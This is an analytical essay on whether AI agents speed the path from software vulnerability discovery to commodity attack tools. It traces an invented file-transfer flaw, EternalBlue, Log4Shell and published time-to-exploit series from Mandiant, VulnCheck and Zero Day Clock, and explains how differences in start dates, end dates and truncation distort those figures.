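# Whether AI shortens the path from vulnerability discovery to commodity attack tools

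## From a software flaw to a ready-made attack tool

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another customer's files or taking over the machine. Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities but use a few to break into thousands of organisations at once. Attacks on that scale involve several separate jobs. Someone has to find the flaw, and someone has to write an exploit, a program or procedure that uses the flaw to produce a real effect. Someone may then turn the exploit into a tool that less skilled people can run, and someone has to use it against victims.

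People have done these jobs for decades, but AI agents (language models that plan and carry out multi-step work with tools) now do some of them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that by October 2025 such agents could discover, prove and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Whether mass attacks arrive sooner as a result also depends on how long the other jobs take. Cutting one job from a month to an afternoon changes little if the next still takes six weeks.

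### One invented flaw, date by date

Suppose a company sells a file-transfer server, and several thousand organisations run it on machines that anyone on the internet can reach. The server has a flaw that lets a stranger run programs on it. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Finds the flaw | An outside researcher |
| 5 March | Reports it to the vendor | The same researcher |
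| 6 April | Releases a fix and a public advisory | The vendor |
| 9 April | Finishes the first working exploit, in private | A criminal group |
| 11 April | Makes the first attack | The same group |
| 14 April | Publishes the CVE record | The vendor |
| 17 April | Publishes exploit code | A second researcher |
| 28 April | Adds a module to a public attack framework | A contributor to the framework |
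| 2 May | Begin mass exploitation | Several other groups |
| 14 May | Lists the flaw as known to be exploited | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Late July | Have mostly installed the fix | The organisations that run the server |

Finding software flaws has long been slow, expensive and skilled work (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Researchers read code, or run automated tools that flag many candidate bugs, and then work out which are real. Many of them work outside the company whose software they search, and collect a bounty from it for each valid report. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024.

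The researcher in the example tells the vendor first and says nothing publicly until a fix is out. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the private period, commonly up to 90 days, is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, sometimes a coordinator who mediates, and the "deployers" who run the software. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, then builds and tests a fix. This work takes engineers who know the product, since a patch has to remove the cause without breaking anything else.

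The advisory of 6 April alerts customers that they should update, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw, and the fix gives them a clue to where it is. Writing the exploit requires understanding the server well enough to turn a mistake in its code into control of the machine. Using it requires different skills: finding exposed servers, getting in unnoticed, and making money or gathering intelligence once inside.

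A CVE record publicly identifies a flaw. The vendor, or another organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, can reserve a number weeks ahead, but the record has no description until it is published. Here the vendor reserved the number in March and filled in the record on 14 April, eight days after publishing its own advisory.

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) has a narrower purpose. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action that users can take. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attempts against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing working exploit code do not count. Other organisations keep KEV catalogues with their own rules.

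### Steps out of order

CERT's researchers reduce this history to six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the public learns of the flaw, users deploy the fix, exploit information becomes public, and attacks begin. *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) describes this as roughly the ideal order, since users are protected before attackers know how to exploit the flaw. The invented flaw does not follow this order, because attacks begin in April and most users patch in July.

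Real flaws depart from this sequence in many ways. In Kenna Security's 2020 study *Prioritization to Prediction*, the Cyentia Institute traced 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 with evidence of attacks. The most common sequence of milestones covered only 16% of them, and there were more than a hundred other sequences besides the ten most common. The fix, CVE record, scanner detection and exploit code tended to arrive close together, in varying order. Exploitation usually began after all of these, though it sometimes began before anyone had reserved a CVE number.

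There are ordinary reasons for this. An attacker may find the flaw first, so the vendor learns of it from a victim. Open-source projects often discuss repairs in public. With Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021, that discussion led to attacks long before users had formal notice or a fix, according to Pauley and colleagues. Leaks can also supply a finished exploit, as in 2017 with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit from the US National Security Agency. If attacks begin during an embargo, the embargo no longer serves its purpose, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises everyone involved to be ready to end it at once and publish whatever advice exists.

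Most flaws also never go through most of the steps. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, about 4%. Mass exploitation, the use of one exploit against many victims chosen because they run the vulnerable software, is rare even among flaws that somebody attacks. Of Kenna Security's 473 vulnerabilities, already a small minority of the more than 18,000 published that year, only about 6% drew exploitation attempts at one organisation in a hundred or more, and three quarters drew attempts at fewer than one in 11,000.

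### Proof of concept, exploit and tool

People use "exploit" for things that differ a good deal in how much harm they can do. The researcher's 5 March report of the file-transfer flaw included a proof of concept, which is code or input that shows the flaw is real. The proof of concept might only crash the server on the researcher's own machine. That is enough to convince a vendor, but it is of little use to a criminal who wants to get into a server and stay there.

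A reliable exploit works on machines its author has never seen. Metasploit, the best-known public framework for running exploits, grades its exploits by reliability. The top grade is for exploits that will never crash the service they attack. The next three grades are, in order, for exploits that detect the target's version automatically, exploits that assume the most common set-up, and exploits that depend on a less common version and cannot reliably detect it. Exploits that succeed at least half the time on common platforms are graded "average". The bottom grade includes those that work 15% of the time or less.

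Moving an exploit up those grades is a large part of packaging, which is the work of making it reliable, general and easy to use. This work is often tedious and involves much testing against old versions and unusual configurations. The result is a commodity attack tool, which can be run by people who could not have written the exploit.

Metasploit handles another part of packaging by supplying everything around the exploit. Rapid7, the company behind it, describes it in *Metasploit Framework* as a modular platform for penetration testing, or attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. An exploit module gains access to a machine, and a payload, a separate ready-made part, determines what happens there afterwards. Other modules scan beforehand or gather information later. Someone who writes a new exploit therefore doesn't have to write the rest, and the user chooses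 parts and fills in settings. This convenience helps criminals as well as hired testers. According to Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit*, new modules arrive in weekly updates.

The second researcher's code from 17 April might have worked on one version of the server, if the reader could repair it. The 28 April module works on most versions for anyone who can use the framework. Exploit databases and news stories can easily record both as "public exploit available".

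### Three times to exploit from one flaw

Time to exploit, the usual measure of how quickly attackers move, is roughly the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and the first known attack. Those who publish the figure define the start and end dates differently.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) measures time to exploit from the earliest sign that anyone knew of the flaw, whether discovery, report or disclosure. For the file-transfer server, that sign came on 2 March and the first attack on 11 April, so the time to exploit is 40 days.

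Others count from the patch's release. In Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the work of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, a negative figure means that exploitation came before the patch. The vendor released its patch on 6 April, so the time to exploitation by this measure is 5 days.

The security firm VulnCheck counts from publication of the CVE record because, as its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reasonably explains, that is when defenders typically first become aware of a vulnerability. The record appeared on 14 April, so by this count the time to exploit is minus 3 days.

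The attackers did the same thing on the same day in all three cases. The attack was an N-day, one that comes after a flaw's disclosure and usually after a fix exists. Customers had had an advisory and a patch for five days. The minus sign could also mislead a reader into calling the attack a zero-day, the exploitation of a flaw before its public disclosure or fix. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity makes this point about the firm's own data in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, noting that for some flaws the advisory came first, then the attack, and the CVE record last.

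The end date is also uncertain. Few victims announce when a break-in happened, so analysts often use the date a catalogue listed the flaw. Here, that changes the interval from VulnCheck's starting point from minus 3 days to 30. Such delays between exploitation and listing are realistic. Pauley and colleagues ran a shifting network of decoy servers on Amazon's cloud from 2021 to 2023, and in half of the cases they compared, the servers recorded exploitation more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw.

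Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, show how common this problem is in the public record. Of their exploitation dates for 3,756 vulnerabilities, 2,401 were catalogue listings and only 875 were first-hand detections. In an earlier run, 40% of the "exploitation" dates were actually days on which someone had published exploit code, because one data feed gave both events the same label. The start dates are also patchy. None of the vulnerabilities had a public date for the report to the vendor, and the few discovery dates were mostly the dates on which a software distributor heard of the flaw. Outsiders therefore could not calculate the 40 days for most real flaws.

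A change in time to exploit is therefore meaningful only within one series that keeps both definitions fixed. Even then, time to exploit covers only part of the path. If AI had let someone finish the 28 April module on 17 April, every version of the figure above would be the same, because the first attack had already happened.

### Where AI might save the time

AI could shorten this path at three different places, and each would leave different marks in the public record.

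One hypothesis is that AI mainly speeds discovery. The file-transfer flaw may have been in the code for ten years before 2 March, and AI might have found it in the first year. Faster discovery should produce more CVE records, more finders with no earlier credits, and more old bugs in software that people had already searched. Lbath and colleagues track all three. The share of flaws already under attack at disclosure should fall if defenders find them first and rise if attackers do. Mosk tests for a fall in a group of large US firms that had early access to an Anthropic model. Either change could happen without anyone writing exploits faster after a patch comes out.

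A second possibility is that AI mainly speeds up the writing and packaging of exploits. The three days between the fix and the first working exploit would shrink to hours, and the code of 17 April and the module of 28 April would both come sooner. Public exploit code should appear sooner after disclosure and cover more than Householder and colleagues' 4% of flaws, including flaws in obscure products that no skilled person had thought worth the effort. Counting exploit files would not be enough to test this, because published code may not work. Better evidence would be tests of whether the code works, earlier framework modules, and first attacks that come sooner after the fix while the number of zero-days stays level.

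AI may instead mainly speed up deployment, the running of exploits against victims. In the example, three weeks pass between the first attack on 11 April and mass exploitation on 2 May. An agent that can choose targets, deal with failures and work inside many networks at once might remove most of that delay. Time to exploit would not capture this change because it is measured only up to the first attack. Incident reports and decoy networks would instead show more victims per attacker, less time between break-in and damage, and a steeper rise in attacks after the first one. As a baseline from before these systems existed, Kenna Security found that attacks on the 2019 vulnerabilities it studied took about two and a half months to spread to half the number of organisations they eventually reached.

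The hypotheses can all be true at once, and some evidence fits more than one of them. A rise in total attacks could mean that attackers have become faster, or that they are working at the same pace with a larger supply of flaws. An attack on the day of disclosure could come from a group that found the flaw itself or from one that built an exploit from the patch that day. Few CVE records list the tool that found the flaw, and few intrusion records list the attacker's tool.

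## EternalBlue and the record before AI

The US National Security Agency wrote EternalBlue to attack a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years. Events moved much faster after Microsoft fixed the flaw and the exploit leaked.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the fix |
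|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, which runs national IT for England's health service, tells hospitals to install it | 3 |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its alert | 45 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| Mid-May | Metasploit gains an EternalBlue module | About 65 |
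| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

The Shadow Brokers, whose members remain unknown, published EternalBlue together with the agency's framework for running exploits. People who downloaded the files did not have to find the flaw or write the exploit, and the agency had already done most of the packaging. They still had to build something around the exploit that would earn money or cause damage, and release it.

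WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, is one of the few cases that allow a direct comparison of the same attack with and without a good exploit. Its developers had written most of their own code before they added EternalBlue. Symantec, a security firm, found versions from February 2017 that spread with stolen passwords and reached only a few organisations. The May version, which used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

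WannaCry came 28 days after the leak, but other criminals used EternalBlue sooner. The security firm Proofpoint found that a quieter campaign was using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software by 2 May, and possibly as early as 24 April. Even with a finished exploit, attackers therefore took between ten days and four weeks to use it on a large scale. Metasploit's module arrived a few days after WannaCry, so it played no part in this first wave.

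The other delay, slow patching, helped the attackers. All the infected NHS organisations had Windows machines that lacked the fix or were too old to receive it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available for 59 days. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and some of these were inside scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on the two alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run England's hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

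WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts. It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption without infection, often because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals diverted ambulances. The National Audit Office estimates that about 19,500 appointments were cancelled, of which NHS England had identified 6,912. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not triggered a shut-off mechanism in WannaCry that evening. In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

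NotPetya did more damage six weeks later. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks with EternalBlue, a second leaked exploit and stolen passwords. The passwords let it reach even patched machines. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and said the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage.

### How long exploits took to write

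The agency has never said how long EternalBlue took to write, so we don't know how much time the leak saved. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research institute RAND, gives the closest thing to a general figure. It uses records of 207 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers that it calls BUSBY. For 159 of the exploits, the records show both when the group found the flaw and when it had a fully working exploit.

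The median gap was 22 days. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, 71% took a month or less, and about a tenth took more than 90 days. The slowest took 955 days.

These are calendar days, not days of work. A developer who got stuck might put an exploit aside for months, until a customer asked for it. BUSBY's developers were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits against products they knew well, so a newcomer would presumably have needed longer. Some exploits took longer to develop because they had to combine several flaws or run on several versions of a product. The two that took longest had reliability problems, and one of them repeatedly worked in the lab but failed outside it. The 22 days therefore include some packaging as well as the initial writing of the exploit.

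The records don't show how long BUSBY took to find each flaw. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than exploiting it. If so, an AI system that wrote exploits instantly would have saved BUSBY about three weeks per exploit, but BUSBY would still have had to do the longer work of finding the flaws.

### How long flaws stayed secret

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between BUSBY discovering a flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which is also used in medicine to estimate lifespans when some patients are still alive. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

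The study's best-known figure is its rediscovery rate, the share of secret flaws that other people find and disclose. The rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Outsiders disclosed about 40% of BUSBY's flaws over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart also divided the record into one-year periods, removed the flaws that had become public in each, and calculated the median share removed, which was about 5.7%. With 90-day periods, the median was 0.87%.

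That last number matters for coordinated disclosure, which usually has a 90-day embargo. Lbath and colleagues point out that the practice rests on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it. BUSBY's experience supports that assumption but may be a poor guide, because its developers looked for flaws to keep and may have searched in different places and with different methods from people who report what they find.

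*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across its data. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for recent flaws in Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Because the study uses bug reports, its data are closer than RAND's to the flaws that an embargo covers. The RAND rate is more relevant to whether a government can keep a flaw secret. The two rates should not be averaged, and neither measures how often criminals find a flaw that someone has just reported.

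Vulnerabilities that attackers keep to themselves tend to stay secret for less time, at least among those that come to light. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used Symantec's records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. The records listed every program file the computers downloaded, whether or not it was known to be harmful at the time. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files linked to flaws with known disclosure dates and searched the older records for them. A copy from before the disclosure date meant a zero-day attack had taken place.

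"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Eleven of them had not previously been recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied.

The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew of, mostly because the malicious files changed from one victim to the next or were documents rather than programs. The records also began only in February 2008, so the earliest attacks appear shorter than they were.

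### What happened after disclosure

After a zero-day became public, attacks exploiting it increased between 2-fold and 100,000-fold, and the number of different malicious files increased at least 183-fold. Bilge and Dumitras attribute most of this to other criminals copying an exploit that worked. EternalBlue followed the same pattern. One agency first used it against chosen targets, and attackers later used it against hundreds of thousands of computers.

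The top of that range is uncertain because the counts before disclosure are file downloads, while the counts after it are detections by antivirus software that had by then been updated to look for the attacks. Some of the rise may therefore come from the change in measurement. That change probably doesn't explain a 100,000-fold increase, but it could easily explain a twofold one.

Published exploit code may also account for part of the rise. People have argued about how much harm such code does since at least 2003, when the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit. Critics predicted that free, working exploits would let unskilled people break into systems they did not understand. Moore and his supporters replied that criminals already shared such code and that administrators needed it to test their defences.

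Even then, attackers could move quickly without a framework. In August 2003, shortly before Metasploit's first release, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Blaster infected Windows machines around the world 26 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

None of the studies here compares attack volumes before and after Metasploit appeared, so they cannot settle the prediction directly. They do show that most published exploit code leads to no observed attack. *Prioritization to Prediction V3*, an early volume of Kenna Security's series with the Cyentia Institute, reports exploit code for 23% of published vulnerabilities and observed attacks on 2%. Even if every attacked flaw had public code, more than nine in ten flaws with public code would have had no observed attack.

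Whether the patch or the exploit code comes first seems to matter more. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction V7* compares how fast several hundred organisations patched with how fast attacks spread from the first organisation to the last. Defenders were ahead for most of the period when the patch came first, but most of that advantage disappeared when the exploit code came first. Ed Bellis, a Kenna executive, puts the attackers' head start in such cases at 47 days (Bellis, in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap*).

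This does not prove that publishing the code caused the attacks. People may write code early for the flaws that attackers already want, and some code becomes public only because someone caught an attack in progress. Kenna also sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, so it had a commercial interest in the result. An average can hide the worst cases. EternalBlue leaked a month after the patch, an order that usually favours defenders, but enough machines were still unpatched for WannaCry to spread.

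### How often and how soon exploit code appeared

The 23% figure is far above the 4% that Householder and colleagues found. They searched two common repositories of public exploits and counted code that appeared within a year, while the Kenna figure is probably based on a broader collection. In both counts, the large majority of flaws had no public exploit.

When exploit code did appear, it usually appeared quickly. Householder and colleagues found a median delay of two days and a mean of 91, which implies that a minority of exploits arrived very late. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counted from the patch and found that most exploits came out within the first week, though the average was 37 days. Exploits also appeared quickly in the 2000s. Stefan Frei examined three archives popular with hackers, in a study summarised by Bilge and Dumitras, and found that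 94% of the exploits for flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007 existed within 30 days of disclosure.

The typical public exploit already took about two days, so AI can save little time there. It could make more difference to the slow minority, and far more to the flaws for which nobody published an exploit. Householder and colleagues found that the type of flaw strongly affects the chance of public exploit code, while severity raises it only slightly, so human exploit writers evidently did not work through flaws in order of severity.

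Public archives are also a poor guide to which exploits attackers have. Of the 18 zero-days in Bilge and Dumitras's study, only four had a recorded date for a public exploit. All four dates were within a day of disclosure, but attackers had already been exploiting those vulnerabilities for at least eight months.

### Log4Shell, a fast case without AI

Log4Shell had almost every feature that speeds up an attack. The flawed component, Log4j, was built into a vast number of products, attackers could reach many of them from the internet, and the exploit was so short that it needed little packaging.

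An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Exploit code was circulating on social media by 9 December, and Apache announced the fixed version within about a day. The internet company Cloudflare later found attempts to exploit the flaw in its records from 1 December, consistent with Pauley and colleagues' finding that public discussion of the repair had revealed it. But Cloudflare saw no mass exploitation until the flaw was widely known. Mass exploitation then began immediately, and Check Point, a security firm, counted more than 800,000 attempted attacks in the first 72 hours.

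Not every attempt to exploit Log4Shell led to a break-in. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The board also reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, and it expected vulnerable copies of the software to remain in use for a decade or longer.

All this happened a year before ChatGPT's release, so an attack that reaches the whole internet within three days of disclosure is not by itself evidence that AI was involved. Some pre-AI cases were slower. In 2023, attacks on the print-management software PaperCut began about five weeks after the fix.

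### The baseline for each step

| Step | Figure before AI agents | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | No figure for time spent | Ablon and Bogart heard in interviews that it usually takes longer than writing the exploit | Hours worked, and failed searches |
| Keeping it secret | 6.9 years on average; others disclose about 5.7% a year | Ablon and Bogart, one group's exploits, 2002–2016 | Flaws that others found and kept quiet |
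| Writing an exploit | Median of 22 days | Ablon and Bogart, 159 zero-day exploits | Exploits that criminals build from a patch |
| Publishing exploit code | About 4% of flaws within a year; median of 2 days where code appears | Householder and colleagues, 75,807 flaws | Whether the code works |
| Packaging | No separate figure | None of these studies | Time from first working code to a tool for the unskilled |
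| First attack after disclosure | Within 30 days for 42% of the flaws that malware used | Bilge and Dumitras, Windows software, 2008–2011 | Attacks on websites, and flaws nobody attacked |
| Spread among victims | About two and a half months to reach half the eventual organisations | Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, flaws from 2019 | Victims per attacker |
| Installing the fix | Median of 100 days; a quarter of flaws still open after a year | Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, client companies | Organisations outside the client base |

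These figures come from different populations and can't be added into one total. BUSBY's 22-day figure is for specialists working in secret on flaws they had found themselves. A criminal who starts from a published patch has a different, perhaps easier, task, and none of the studies here measured how long it takes.

The most awkward gap in the record is how long packaging takes. EternalBlue provides only one observation, about a month from the leak to the Metasploit module, and the module's developers had a finished tool to work from. The figures are also old. Most describe the years before 2017, while Mandiant's yearly figures for time to exploit begin with 2018, so there are no earlier figures measured the same way to compare with the decline Mandiant recorded.

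## How fast disclosed flaws are attacked, 2018 to 2026

In Mandiant's data, the mean time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 44 days, then 32, then 5 in 2023 and minus 1 in 2024. Google Cloud estimates minus 7 for 2025, which means that the first known attack came on average a week before the patch.

Other organisations have measured the same change and got very different results. Rapid7's median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a much longer median, at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public website about how quickly attackers exploit flaws, shows the steepest fall. Its *Methodology* lists a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018 and zero for flaws from 2025. Lbath and colleagues, some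 of whom work at NIST, the US standards agency, looked for a similar fall in the public records and found no noticeable change since 2022.

| Series | Start date | End date | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known attack | Exploited flaws known to Mandiant | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, minus 1 in 2024, minus 7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median fell from 8.5 days to 5 |
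| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the period, however old | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest date in a catalogue or, for some older flaws, of exploit code | Exploited flaws, grouped by the year in their CVE number | Median of 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023, 0 for 2025 |
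| Lbath and colleagues | Publication of the CVE record | Listing by CISA | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

### One catalogue, several answers

Analysts disagree in large part because they count different flaws. For example, several analysts have used CISA's catalogue and reached different answers.

In *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, Heaton (2026), who runs a small British consultancy, counted 1,732 flaws in the catalogue. The median time from publication to listing was 242 days, and 45% of the flaws took more than a year. Lbath and colleagues found a median of a few days because they counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Both calculations can be right, since Heaton was asking whether old flaws still need patching, which they do, while Lbath and colleagues were asking whether attacks are coming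 sooner.

The choice of flaws can also make an ordinary figure sound alarming. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In Heaton's count, CISA listed only 25% of flaws within a week. Excluding every flaw that took longer than 30 days raises that share to 77%, without any change in attackers' behavior. Rapid7's 71% is evidence of a speed-up only if earlier quarters had a lower share under the same limit on the age of the flaws.

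The catalogue's age causes another distortion, because CISA only opened it in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw in June 2018, a month after its publication, the listing date would still give a delay of at least three and a half years. Flaws published after the catalogue opened don't have this problem. When flaws are grouped by year of publication, the measured delay will therefore fall steeply around 2021 even if attackers kept the same pace.

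Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, checked the fall against the European Union's vulnerability database. The median there was 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023. He points out that 99.8% of the exploited flaws in the European database are also in CISA's catalogue, so he treats it as the same data under a different dating rule rather than as independent confirmation. He relies only on flaws published after the catalogue opened in November 2021. Most of that year's flaws were published before then, so the fall from 202 days to 24 is also suspect, which leaves a fall from 24 days to 5.

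Zero Day Clock's figures for 2018 to 2020 have the same weakness, because VulnCheck, its other main source, did not exist before 2021 either. The site tries to fill the gap by using the date exploit code was published for some older flaws. This shortens the early medians, so it can't have caused the fall in the medians over time. It also means the figures for the early and late years partly measure different events.

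### Late attacks that have not happened yet

Attackers appear to exploit recent flaws quickly because the slower attacks have not happened yet. Suppose four flaws are published on the same day, and attackers exploit them 0, 100, 400 and 1,000 days later. The median delay is 250 days, but an analyst who checks 180 days after publication sees only the first two attacks and calculates a median of 50 days.

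The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but the other two flaws are missing from the sample because a flaw enters a list of exploited vulnerabilities only after somebody exploits it. Statisticians call this right truncation, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't fix it. It affects every series that groups flaws by publication date and compares old groups with new ones, unless the analyst follows each group for the same length of time after publication.

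Zero Day Clock's yearly table doesn't give each year's flaws the same amount of time to attract an attack. Flaws from 2018 have had eight years, while those from 2026 have had only a few months. In May, the site listed 44 exploited flaws from 2026, with a mean delay of 2.4 days. On 1 July, Mayoral-Vilches found about 73 flaws and a mean of roughly three hours. By 23 July the mean was minus 8 hours, compared with 21.5 days for 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand (2026), which announced that the window for patching had closed. A handful of year-long delays would have raised the 2026 mean by weeks, but no flaw from that year could have had such a delay by then.

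The same article reports that more than 80% of the exploited flaws from 2026 were zero-days. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year is 23.43%, even though Zero Day Clock takes much of its data from VulnCheck. Most of the difference comes from how the two count older flaws. If attackers first exploited a 2023 flaw in March 2026, VulnCheck counts it under 2026 and Zero Day Clock counts it under 2023. Including such flaws lowers VulnCheck's share of zero-days.

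By September 2026, Zero Day Clock had switched to comparing how many of each year's flaws were attacked within 90 days of publication, so that old and new flaws had the same amount of time to be attacked. Its main chart also had a notice that the dates were when flaws were listed in a catalogue, not when they were attacked.

### CVE dates and disclosure dates

*Zero Day Clock* (2026), an article on the security blog jericho.blog, criticises the site's start dates. Its author works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the site's sources, and has spent years recording each flaw's actual disclosure date, which CVE records don't contain. In an extreme case, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 has a CVE number from 1999.

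Late CVE records make some flaws look like zero-days when they aren't, as with the invented file-transfer flaw, which attackers exploited after the advisory but before the CVE record. VulnDB listed 89 zero-days for 2024, and Zero Day Clock listed 320. VulnDB's lower count isn't simply due to a smaller collection, because it listed more exploited flaws overall than any of the public catalogues.

The blog's author concludes that the chart "shows more of a data skew than anything else". That may go too far, since the author could not check the site's raw data and some of the fall could be real. But an error of this size matters a great deal when the median is close to zero. Moving a few hundred flaws from two days before disclosure to two days after it would change the yearly median from an attack before anyone could patch to an attack within a week of disclosure.

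Zero Day Clock has also changed which event it counts as the end of the delay. Its early method used the "first working exploit" and took the earliest date from any of six sources. Its later method counts only confirmed attacks, so figures from the two versions can't be combined into one trend.

### Zero-days in Mandiant's mean

Mandiant counts from the patch date, so it avoids the problem with CVE dates. But its mean has a different problem because it combines two kinds of attack.

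Google Threat Intelligence Group's review of 2025 defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. By that definition, every negative delay in Mandiant's data is a zero-day. The mean delays for 2024 and 2025 were negative, so Mandiant must have counted zero-days in those years. Google Cloud's summary doesn't say whether Mandiant also counted them in 2018, when the mean was 63 days, or in the years between. If it didn't, the early and late figures measure different things, and the fall between them means very little.

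If Mandiant did count zero-days every year, the mean still depends heavily on their share of the flaws. Suppose that attackers always exploit N-days 20 days after the patch and zero-days 30 days before it. If 30% of the flaws are zero-days, the mean is 5 days. At 42% it is minus 1, and at 54% it is minus 7. These means match Mandiant's results for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The percentages and delays are invented to fit, so they don't show what really happened, only that a changing mix of flaws could produce the whole decline since 2023.

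A rise in zero-days would be bad for defenders, who can't install a patch that doesn't exist. But it would be evidence about who finds flaws first, not about how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an exploit. Slow vendors also lower the mean. If a vendor takes an extra month to fix a flaw already under attack, the delay for that flaw becomes 30 days more negative without any change in the attackers' behavior.

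The flaws Mandiant sees may be unusual as well. *M-Trends* draws on investigations of serious break-ins, and Google Cloud links the minus 7 figure to espionage groups that attack routers and other network-edge equipment. Such groups have the money and patience to find their own flaws. An ordinary company worried about criminals copying a published exploit would learn more from separate figures for N-days.

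### VulnCheck's median and the first month

VulnCheck groups flaws by when it added them to its catalogue, so its results don't depend on waiting for late attacks on new flaws. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, including old ones that attackers had only just started to use. The fall in its median from 120 days to 80 is therefore harder to dismiss than the fall Zero Day Clock reports.

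However, the quickest attacks did not become more common. In 2024, 23.6% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record was published. The share rose to 28.93% in 2025 and fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. In Garrity's half-yearly groups, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was steady, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in the first half of 2026. The latest number may still rise because some flaws from June had not yet had a full 31 days.

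If early attacks stayed level while the median fell, the change must have come from the flaws that attackers reach after the first month. Either attackers reached those flaws sooner, or VulnCheck added fewer very old ones. AI could plausibly help attackers reach them sooner, since an attacker who once had no time to study a two-month-old patch for an obscure product might now ask a model to do it.

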